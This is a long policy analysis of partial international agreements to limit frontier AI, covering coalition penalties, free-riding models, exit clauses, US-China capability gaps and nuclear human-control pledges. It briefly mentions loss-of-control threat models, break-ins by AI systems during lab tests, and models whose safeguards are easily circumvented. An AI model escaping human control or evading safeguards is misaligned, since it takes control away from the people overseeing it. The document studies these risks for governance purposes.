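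Trump and Amodei also disagree about how close the race is. Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot", while Amodei said at Davos that the country's adversaries were moving at a similar pace. If Trump is right, the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead. If Amodei is right, slowing down could cost it the lead, but it would not be very secure if it raced either, because China would be close behind.

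McBride and Thierer argue that other countries would use any American restraint to catch up or overtake. They add that states cheat on treaties when their security is at stake, and that checking compliance would require access to models and code that no developer would grant. The points about cheating and compliance apply mostly to an agreement that the rival has signed, and inspectors don't need the code to check a compute cap. Losing ground to a rival that hasn't signed remains a problem. McBride and Thierer also doubt that AI will create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats, and anyone who shares that doubt has little reason to want even a universal limit.

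How much power a coalition would lose depends on what it restricts. A cap on the largest training runs would still allow an army to use existing models to analyse intelligence or guide drones. Middle powers would lose little at first, but they would lose more if they later wanted to build their own frontier models, particularly if the United States continued to withhold its best models from them. The claim that limits weaken the countries that join is therefore stronger against strict, permanent limits than against modest ones that members can revise.

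A partial agreement might also make people feel safer than they are. Governments might then spend less on preparing for an accident abroad, and voters might stop asking for more. Something similar happened with Anthropic's promise. Williams and Freund write that many people thought it was binding despite the escape clause, and that the company failed to correct them.

Anthropic now has to publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months. A coalition could do the same and include the danger from projects outside it, so nobody would have to guess how much protection the agreement gave. Such reports would depend on their authors' honesty, and Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Independent inspectors would make a coalition's reports more credible, although they would know less about the absent state than about the members.

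### A coalition of democracies only

Amodei has proposed an international coalition despite his doubts about slowing down alone. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for governments to be able to block dangerous models. In Ryan's description, independent assessors would test models above a compute threshold for cyberattack and biological weapon risks, loss of control, and the ability to speed up those dangers through automated research. A group of democracies would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access to them. Other countries might join in the longer term.

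Ryan supports the domestic half of this plan but thinks the international half would fail. The coalition could not inspect projects in the countries it excluded, and some of the most dangerous projects might be there. Those countries would also have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. He is especially concerned about poorer countries with weak hospitals and computer defences, which could suffer badly from an AI-assisted attack but would have no say in the rules. He prefers the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors as a model, because states designed that system for rivals as well as friends.

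Ryan accepts that inspection is harder for biology and computing. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiations. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing checks for AI early. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on them, and a body with broad membership to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

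Ryan's criticism applies only partly to a coalition that a leading state has refused to join. The coalition still could not inspect that state's laboratories. But if membership were open, the absent state could not fairly complain that others had shut it out. Members could also meet some of his concerns by giving vulnerable countries a role in writing the rules.

Ryan's own proposal would need the leading states even more than Amodei's does, since a global body could not restrict American models without American consent. Trump's speech at the UN suggests he would refuse. For now, the realistic alternative to a limited coalition may be no binding agreement. Ryan doesn't show that having no agreement would be safer.

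Countries could also split into competing groups. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in China and does not have the United States as a founder. The division is not complete, since less than seven weeks later ministers from the Group of 20, including China's, agreed on a statement in favour of innovation. But if a Chinese-led group and a group of democracies each wrote their own AI rules, developers in either group could cite the other's weaker rules when lobbying for looser ones at home. Anthropic recommends that countries align their rules to avoid this kind of race to the bottom, but that would be difficult for two groups that exist partly to compete with each other.

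## Coalitions meant to bring the absent state in

Some supporters of partial agreements agree with sceptics that a coalition without the United States or China would leave most of the danger in place. But they think it could make staying out so disadvantageous that the absent state eventually joins.

In late 2025, a group of researchers published a plan along these lines for middle powers. The plan doesn't assume that either leading state will cooperate at first. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same group, argued that middle powers will lose diplomatic influence if companies in the leading states automate large parts of the economy. A middle power that can neither win the race nor stop it may have to make what the group calls a "Vassal's Wager", siding with one leading state and hoping that state will respect its independence after winning. The wager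 fails if the winner loses control of its own AI, which the weaker ally can do little to prevent.

### The middle-power plan

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. Until then, a government could show that it was willing to take part without giving up much or provoking Washington and Beijing on its own. Rich countries would find the population threshold harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada together produce about a quarter of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need a populous partner such as India.

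Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of outsiders' AI services. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose them at the same time. An outsider would know beforehand which penalty each step would bring, and if it retaliated, it would have to confront the whole coalition.

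An outsider could avoid the penalties by accepting limits and inspections. The plan leaves their design to others but suggests using the verification articles that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI.

The most controversial proposal is that members declare the most dangerous kinds of AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that a member could claim a right to use force against them in self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and few governments would now call a training run an armed attack. The group admits that its measures depart from established custom, but argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which let rivals deter one another indefinitely. A country that fully automated AI research might keep extending its lead until no rival could resist it.

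The group hopes that rivalry between the leading states would eventually help the coalition. If China joined, for example, the United States would face an embargo from China as well as from the middle powers. Each leading state could therefore seriously harm the other by joining first and leaving it almost alone outside the coalition.

The group thinks that diplomacy and trade pressure might be enough if the coalition formed early. But once a leading state believed that superintelligence was within reach, even complete economic isolation might not stop it, because it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

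### Why states stay out

Economists have studied a similar problem, called free-riding, in environmental treaties. A country that stays out of a climate agreement still benefits when others cut their emissions, and it avoids the cost of cutting its own. States have the same incentive to stay out of AI limits if restraint by some makes all of them safer.

Suppose there are ten identical states. When one holds back, every state, including itself, gains 1, but the state holding back also loses 3.5. A state that held back alone would gain 1 and lose 3.5, a net loss of 2.5. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, a net gain of 6.5.

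| States that hold back | Net gain for each of them | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Without penalties, four states join and six free-ride. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by continuing to hold back, so they would stop too. The state that left would then get nothing instead of 0.5, so none of the four wants to leave. But a fifth state would get 1.5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it stays out. The ten states gain 26 in total, against 65 if all of them held back.

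The four stay together because the coalition does less when a member leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, likens this to a carrot and a stick, and notes that the coalition also harms itself when it cuts back.

No world government can force countries to keep a treaty, so members must find it in their own interest to stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines two mathematical models of such treaties and finds that the treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the view that only small groups can hold together with some economists' more hopeful view that all countries can form one stable coalition.

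A large coalition could hold together if its members credibly threatened to dissolve it whenever anyone left. In the example, a state that left the full group of ten would then gain nothing instead of 6.5. But the threat is hard to believe, because the nine remaining states would still gain 5.5 each by carrying on.

A penalty on outsiders works better. A state that joins loses 2.5 more than it gains from its own restraint, however many others have joined. If outsiders face a penalty above 2.5, every state is better off joining, so all ten join and none incurs the penalty. The total gain rises from 26 to 65.

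The example assumes a fixed penalty, but in practice the penalty would grow with the coalition. If each member could impose a penalty of 0.5, four members could impose only 2, which is too little to attract a fifth state. Six members could impose 3, which would be enough to make the remaining states join, so the hard part is getting from four members to six.

The 20% thresholds in the middle-power plan are meant to stop members from acting while they are too weak, but economic size is only a rough guide to strength. Two of the ten states in the example would have 20% of the output but could impose a penalty of only 1. In AI, a small country that makes something essential for advanced chips could impose a larger penalty than its share of world output suggests.

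### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used a numerical model to test a penalty for staying out of a climate agreement. The model divides the world into 15 regions, and each decides whether to join a club whose members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions. Members also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. Nordhaus tried four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%.

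With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. With a carbon price of $25 a ton and a 3% tariff, the club achieved all the economic gains available from cooperation. In one of his examples, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if the other rich countries joined and there was no tariff. A 4% tariff would make it $44.1 billion a year better off inside, partly because it would collect tariffs from the countries still outside.

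The results were much worse at $100 a ton, where even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. At most tariff rates, the majority preferred the penalty to the expense of cutting emissions that deeply. With few members, the club covered little of the outsiders' trade, so the penalty was also small. A leading state would give up a great deal by halting frontier AI development, so a halt looks more like the $100 target than the $25 one. A coalition that asked for less, such as independent tests before a model's release, might attract more members with the same penalties.

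Two of Nordhaus's assumptions suit tariffs better than AI controls. The first is that small tariffs make the countries that impose them slightly richer at outsiders' expense, so members are glad to apply them, whereas a country that stops selling chipmaking equipment loses revenue. The second is that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation. An AI coalition could hardly expect the United States or China to accept such a rule.

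### The Montreal Protocol

The best real example of this approach is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It began with 24 countries, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries stopped using CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

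The treaty restricted trade with non-member countries in the chemicals and in many products that used them. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the treaty's success to the threat of these restrictions. The restrictions also reduced leakage. As *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out, a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by moving to a non-member country and selling back to customers in member countries.

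But the treaty had other advantages. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes for CFCs and a danger the public could easily understand, skin cancer. Most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and it made sense for some influential ones to act alone. In the ten-state example, such a country would gain more from its own restraint than the 3.5 it cost, so it would need no penalty.

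Help for poorer countries mattered too. China and India stayed out at first and joined in the early 1990s, after the members agreed to set up a fund to pay for switching to other chemicals. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. This makes it hard to say how much the trade rules achieved by themselves.

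The protocol is good evidence that trade rules can help a coalition grow once it includes the main producers. At least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the chemicals had to ratify it before it could take effect. The middle-power plan sets its threshold by output and population, so it could start without either of the countries that build frontier AI. Those countries also have no substitute for frontier AI that would give them the same military and commercial advantages.

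### When the outsider is a leading state

The ten states in the example are equal, but a leading state's companies would give up more income than the others', and its armed forces might give up a technological advantage. Suppose one of the ten gives up 12 by holding back, instead of 3.5. The penalty would then have to exceed 11 to bring it in. This state would be worse off by 2 even if everyone else held back, because it would gain 10 and give up 12. It would therefore prefer to have no agreement, whereas a free rider wants the agreement to succeed.

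Washington may see no reason to join, which is a serious objection to the middle-power plan. A government that shares Trump's belief in a race with a single winner would expect to lose a great deal by holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies that the same belief should make the United States afraid of racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might start a war to prevent the United States from getting it. A race would also increase the risk that nobody controlled the result, and winning could concentrate enough power to undermine democracy at home.

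If they are right, the United States would lose much less than 12 from restraint by both leading states, and might even find it worthwhile without any penalty. But their argument is about what American leaders should believe, and a coalition has to deal with those leaders' actual beliefs. Evidence that changed their minds about the danger could therefore be more useful than a larger embargo.

A leading state that stays out also makes restraint less valuable to the others. If most of the danger comes from its projects, restraint by each of the other nine states might be worth only 0.3 to each member while those projects continue. With all nine in the coalition, each would gain 2.7 and give up 3.5, a net loss of 0.8. They would be better off without a coalition unless they expected it to bring the leader in. If success would give each of them 6.5, the attempt would be worthwhile with a chance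 of success above about 11%, before counting what they would lose by imposing the penalties. Members could therefore rationally back a plan that would probably fail if they had enough to gain from its success.

That chance would shrink as AI improved. The closer a leading state thought it was to superintelligence, the more it would expect to lose by stopping, and the larger the penalty would have to be. The middle powers might also become less able to hurt it, since a country that had automated much of its economy would depend less on foreign workers and suppliers.

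The group behind the plan offers the partial answer that severe economic measures could slow a leading state's AI programme even if they did not stop it, which would give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. But a leading state might respond to those preparations by speeding up, and most middle powers have no nuclear weapons to deter it with.

### American pressure on the members

The plan relies on members sharing the cost of retaliation, but the United States could threaten them one at a time and offer each a private deal. In the ten-state example, if retaliation cost each member 1, the penalty needed to make other states join would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. A small country would have to weigh the coalition's penalty for staying out against US retaliation for joining.

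Middle powers are already cautious about American trade threats. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes commitments that shape Europe's AI policy and are meant to avoid higher US tariffs and export controls, including buying large volumes of American AI chips and investing hundreds of billions of euros in the United States. Each chip purchase makes it harder for a European government to join an embargo on the United States.

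Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that the United States would react even to a much milder coalition, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool money and technology to depend less on foreign AI. Washington could put conditions on licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or restrict semiconductor trade. It could also use its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, would be exposed to such measures because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

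In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most capable models. The company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. A foreign government that relied on them would have lost access even if it had done nothing to offend Washington.

The United States may also object to the existence of a separate coalition. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. According to an August 2026 Reuters report cited by Brookings, the State Department has drafted a letter telling partners that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target seems to be China's new AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover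 a group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

Middle powers have some protection because the United States also depends on them for chipmaking machines, memory chips and specialised materials. Brookings nevertheless advises them not to use these supplies as a threat, because that would invite a confrontation they should be trying to avoid, whereas the middle-power plan requires them to risk one.

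Elbridge Colby, a senior US defence official, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for acting together, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. He has an interest in saying so, but the coalition would have to unite countries with very different ties to Washington and Beijing. The group behind the plan has suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but accepts that these would not be enough unless leaders were deeply convinced of the danger. A prime minister who thought that American superintelligence would end the country's independence even if all went well would be hard to tempt into defecting, unlike one who mainly wanted better trade terms.

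### Bargaining with Washington instead

Forethought, a research organisation, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It thinks American companies are most likely to develop superintelligence, but that China has a real chance, so the United States needs its allies' help. It says middle powers should give that help and, in return, insist on access to the best American AI for their companies and armed forces.

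Allies could strengthen their position by hosting data centres for American AI companies and investing in those companies. They could also support American foreign policy, which would give Washington a reason to keep them strong. But they would need an alternative in case the United States refused, and Forethought thinks the only realistic one is China, so allies should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment there instead. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, to destroy the computers if Washington broke its promise.

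If the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone, its allies should first demand a pause or a slowdown. Forethought thinks Washington might refuse, and that a pause would only delay superintelligence. The allies should therefore also demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack or subdue them. Forethought admits this might seem insane to Americans, since they would have to permanently give up control of their own AI. It would also be very hard to check that the AI had been built this way.

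Other advisers put less weight on confrontation with either leading state. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) say middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Chatham House suggests that some could gain influence by making themselves indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. That would also help with a more confrontational strategy, since a country needs something valuable to sell before it can threaten to withhold it.

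Forethought's approach requires less of middle powers and is closer to what they are doing now. It mainly addresses the danger that one state will dominate the others. It does less to prevent loss of control of AI, and helping the United States beat China could make that danger worse by speeding up development. Forethought itself warns that stronger middle powers could add to the competition, and that alerting them to the prospect of superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

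Both strategies depend on the same chips and equipment. A country that has promised them to the United States in exchange for access to American AI can't easily withhold them to force a halt. It could bargain for access now and threaten to withhold them later, but by then it would be relying on American AI. Forethought expects middle powers to lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, which is also why the rival plan has a coalition form early.

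### Leaving the agreement

A coalition must also persuade its members to stay. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites work that separates the incentives to join, to remain and to obey the rules while a member. Easy exit makes a government more willing to join, because it can leave when circumstances change, but it weakens the incentive to remain and gives other members less reason to count on that government.

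Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a cap on training compute should end. He assumes that China and all NATO members have signed and that some weaker state has not. He would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, a period he derives from the time it takes to build a data centre.

In Finke's scenario, an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap by the time the building is finished, or they could lose their lead. The fastest plan for a very large data centre (about a gigawatt) allows 12 months, but the quickest construction of any frontier data centre so far took about four, so Finke chose a four-month notice period. That is fairly short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 international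 agreements, about 28% had notice periods as short or shorter.

The four-month figure depends on the members being unable to prevent or predict the outsider's construction. If they could monitor large computing sites worldwide, they would have earlier warning and could agree to a longer notice period. If construction became faster, four months might be too long. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because states have used such clauses controversially in nuclear treaties.

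Without an exit clause, a member might still claim a right to leave. International law sometimes allows this after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could qualify. But the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. Countries that signed knowing that a leading state had refused to join could hardly claim that its progress was unforeseen, so a partial agreement needs to state its exit terms clearly.

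Finke's four-month notice period would leave the United States little margin if it joined and China did not. He cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. If Chinese developers kept their previous pace, the United States would have to give notice by the end of the third month to be free to resume before they caught up. Under the 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft, it would still be bound for about five months after China caught up, even if it gave notice on the first day.

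If the United States were the absent state, the members would have no lead to protect. They would be more likely to leave because of American threats, and a short notice period would help the United States, since it would have to keep pressure on each member for only a few months. Longer notice or heavy penalties for leaving would make it harder to push members out, but would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

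Finke recommends that the agreement as a whole last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A fixed term might reassure a hesitant government that it was not giving up AI development for good. But an absent state that expected the coalition to break up after five years might decide to bear the penalties until then.

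## Which risks fall when only some developers stop

A coalition may wait years for the absent state to join, and that state's developers will keep working in the meantime. Whether the members' restraint makes anyone safer during those years depends on the kind of risk. Some risks grow with the number of developers, because each one can cause its own disaster. Others depend only on how capable the most advanced system is, whoever builds it.

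### When each developer adds its own risk

Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that both avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If an agreement stops one developer but the other ignores it, the total risk falls to 10%, a reduction of almost half.

The developer that continues might become more dangerous, for example by cutting its safety tests to take the lead. But the agreement increases the total risk only if that developer's own risk rises above 19%, nearly twice what it was.

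More generally, let a be the risk from the developer that stops and b the risk from the other. Their combined risk before the agreement is a + b − ab, where the last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both cause a catastrophe. If the remaining developer's risk changes to b′, the agreement lowers the total as long as

b′ < a + b − ab

The remaining developer's risk can therefore rise by up to a(1 − b), slightly less than the risk the other developer used to pose, before the agreement increases total risk. This leaves a coalition of careful states little margin. If one developer poses a 2% risk and another a 10% risk, the total is 11.8%. If the careful developer stops, a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the other's risk cancels the benefit. If the reckless developer stops instead, the careful one's risk could rise almost sixfold before the agreement did any harm.

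With a milder limit, a smaller rise in the other developer's risk in response would also be enough to cancel the benefit. If the limit cut one developer's risk from 10% to 5%, total risk would fall only if the other's stayed below about 14.7%, instead of 19%.

This assumes that the two risks are independent. The more flaws the developers' systems share, the less the overall risk falls when one developer stops. A smaller increase in the other developer's risk would then be enough to make the agreement harmful.

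Nobody has reliable figures to put into the formula. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but that estimate covers all developers together.

### When only the frontier matters

If the danger comes only from the most capable system, a halt by the second-place developer has no direct effect on it, because the leader still builds that system.

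If the leader halts and its rival keeps the same speed, the halt delays the frontier by at most the length of the lead. For example, if the leader is seven months ahead when it stops, the frontier doesn't advance for seven months. Then the rival passes the leader, and every later advance comes seven months later than it would have without the halt.

A compute cap slows the leader without stopping it, and it can't delay the frontier by more than the leader's lead. If a cap halved the speed of American progress while China was seven months behind, China would catch up after 14 months. The frontier would then be seven months behind schedule, and the delay would stop growing.

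The delay could be longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused them of extracting capabilities from American systems, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### How far ahead the United States is

Finke's estimate of seven months matches the average gap between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured since 2023. Epoch combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, every frontier model in the period was American, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months.

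Most estimates from 2026 put the leading Chinese models four to ten months behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months.

CAISI's figure is probably nearer the truth. It committed to its tests in advance, and some are private, so a developer can't easily prepare a model for those. The gap also varied by subject. DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American one in mathematics, but scored 44% against 78% on a private programming test.

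Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher, also found that Chinese models were further behind on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months), according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese laboratories are teaching to the test, perhaps without meaning to.

The next major Chinese release, in June, did better. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months before it, in December. David Sacks, the White House's former senior AI adviser, had put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

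The best Chinese model scores only 2.7% behind the best American one in Stanford University's annual AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026). That gap is hard to convert into a lead in months. A small difference in scores can also mean a large difference in ability if both models are close to the top of the scale.

It is unclear whether the lead is growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's data showed it widening in the spring, while the research firm Artificial Analysis found it roughly constant. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lead could reach nine months, partly because of export controls. A single release can also change the lead a good deal. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and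 ninth by mid-September.

Seven months is still a reasonable working figure, but these comparisons use only released models. Either country might have much better unreleased models, and an agreement's effect on the frontier would depend on those too.

### What a delay of seven months could buy

There seems to be no good measure of how much safety work seven months would allow. How much the delay helps depends mostly on how much work remains. If researchers need anywhere from zero to ten more years to learn how to control superintelligence, with every length of time equally likely, each month of delay adds 1/120 to the chance that they finish before someone builds it. Seven months then adds about six percentage points. The same delay adds only about two points if the range is zero to thirty years, and about 29 if it is zero to two years.

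Scher and colleagues, at the pessimistic end, think the work could take decades. They argue that developers have yet to solve far easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers. On that view, a seven-month delay is worth having but is nowhere near enough to solve the problem.

The companies that stopped could make better use of the delay by moving their staff to safety research. If that doubled the pace of the work, seven months would produce as much safety research as fourteen months at the earlier pace. It would still be hard to know when the researchers had done enough. Finke regards this as an open problem even if both leading states signed an agreement.

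If the United States stopped for good and China did not, Chinese developers would build the first dangerous system, so American safety research would help only if they adopted it. American developers could publish their methods, but a rival in a hurry might ignore any that were expensive or slow.

The United States could instead pause for four months of its seven-month lead and resume while still three months ahead. The delay would be shorter, but American developers could apply what they had learned to the first dangerous system themselves. The country could do this only once, because it would not regain those four months unless China also slowed down.

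### MIRI's ratings of four dangers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four dangers under four possible futures. It uses "lock-in" to mean a harmful state of affairs that nobody can reverse, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
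| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two MIRI researchers who favour a halt, and none of the four futures is a partial agreement. But the ratings show how a policy can lower one danger and leave the others high. For example, a US government project would keep dangerous models away from criminals but make war with a rival more likely. A partial agreement could have similarly mixed effects.

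### Loss of control

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other dangers but not a superintelligence it could no longer control. Until someone builds a system capable of permanently escaping human control, this risk comes from the most advanced developers. After that, every developer with such a system adds another chance of disaster.

An American halt below that level would therefore delay the first such system by about seven months and leave fewer projects building others afterwards. A Chinese halt would only reduce the number of later attempts, which would help little if the first attempt is almost certain to be fatal.

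Limiting only some developers can still prevent smaller losses of control, such as the break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's tests led to break-ins separately, so a limit on either company could have prevented some of them. The two-developer example is a fair guide for accidents of this size, and a halt by either a leader or a follower helps.

### Misuse of released models

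Criminals looking for a model with weak safeguards will often choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify because its developer publishes its internal parameters. CAISI warns that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards hold up well against prompts designed to trick the model.

The strongest open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the gap on cyberattack skills at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

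All the open-weight models in these cyber comparisons are Chinese. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved developing software attacks, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Kimi K3 is better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards also failed to stop it from helping with them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

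A Chinese halt could reduce this danger more than an American one, even though China is behind. If China stopped releasing stronger open-weight models, criminals could still use copies already downloaded and any models released by developers elsewhere, such as OpenAI, which published an open-weight model in August 2025. But the models available to criminals would probably improve more slowly.

If the United States stopped and China did not, Chinese companies would keep releasing models, and misuse could become more harmful. American companies can currently let software makers use a new model to find and repair flaws before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Suppose an American company is on track to build a model in January that can find a new type of flaw, and a Chinese company will release an equivalent in June. Defenders would have five months to make repairs. If the American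 company stops in December, the Chinese model still comes out in June, and defenders lose those five months.

A coalition could avoid this by letting members build such models for defensive work under strict security. That would weaken the limit on frontier development, so a coalition worried mainly about superintelligence might refuse to allow it.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The case for partial commitments is stronger where each state can cause an accident with its own weapons. If a country let software order a nuclear launch, a faulty sensor or a programming error could start a war. A country that kept people in charge of its own weapons would remove one possible source of such a war, whatever its rivals did.

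Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of five nuclear states has a 1% chance of launching by mistake because of software. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 4.9%. If four of them eliminate their risk by requiring a human to decide on any launch, the total falls to 1%. The fifth state's refusal reduces the benefit but doesn't cancel it.

Human control also helps when another country makes the mistake. If one country's computers wrongly reported an attack and its forces went on alert, an automated system in a rival country might classify the alert as preparation for a real strike. A human commander could wait or call the other side. Each additional state that keeps people in charge makes it less likely that a false alarm will lead to war through automated responses on both sides.

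The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China joined them in November 2024 through an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

Russia claims to follow much the same practice as the other four states but refuses to let a joint text mention AI in nuclear command. In a paper for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it stated that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment" over its nuclear weapons. Strategic Simplicity, whose newsletter *Messages from Moscow* quotes the paper, knows of no earlier Russian statement like it. But InDepthNews reports that Russia alone opposed language on the subject in drafts of the conference's final document,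 and that the negotiators removed it. Russia's own statement describes a national policy and gives other countries no way to check it.

Members give up little by making these commitments. A state gains nothing from launching by accident, so it can rule that out without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The main exception is a government that fears an attack could destroy its weapons before anyone had time to decide whether to launch them. It might want an automatic response, although submarines that can survive a first strike make one less necessary.

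States give up little by making these commitments, which is also a reason not to expect too much from the commitments. Presidents and generals presumably want to keep control of nuclear weapons anyway. The commitments might stop a future government from automating a launch in a crisis, but nobody can say how likely a government would be to do that without them.

The commitments also allow software to influence the people in charge. American, Chinese and Russian officials all emphasise that AI is useful for supporting command decisions, according to a comparison reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. A president with ten minutes to decide would have little chance to question a computer's warning of incoming missiles. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* argues that AI in nuclear operations will probably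 make miscalculation more likely. The Observer Research Foundation counters that better analysis of sensor data could reduce false alarms. Both could be right about different systems, so banning all AI in early warning might do harm, but requiring people to make the final decision has few drawbacks.

Other military accidents follow the same pattern when each army's weapons can fail separately. But an army might gain more from a drone that fires without approval than from an automated nuclear launch, so its rivals would find it harder to forgo such drones on their own.

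### War between the leading states

The risk of a deliberate war depends on how the leading states see each other, so neither calculation fits it well. A government might attack because it feared that its rival's AI would soon make resistance impossible. If the United States stopped, the Chinese government would probably be less afraid of this for some months. Once China had moved ahead, the US government would have the same reason to be afraid.

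If China stopped and the United States did not, the gap between their AI capabilities would widen every month. Chinese leaders might then decide that stopping had been a mistake and consider sabotaging US projects before it was too late. Barnett and Scher rate war as a high risk where countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, even though the threats slow AI development. A coalition that tried to impose its limits on a leading state by force would face a similar danger. A coalition that restricted only its own members would avoid that route to war, but the leading state could still become much more powerful than them.

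### Domination by one state

The danger of domination grows with the gap between the leading states, and a partial limit would almost certainly change that gap. If the United States stopped and China kept its speed, China would catch up in about seven months and be seven months ahead after 14. American domination would become less likely and Chinese domination more likely. If China stopped instead, the American lead would grow by a month every month.

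CAISI's results give some idea of what a seven-month lead means. CAISI used a statistical model to estimate that GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. Present models are not powerful enough for this advantage to let one country rule the others. The same lead could matter far more if AI systems were doing most AI research and each month brought larger advances.

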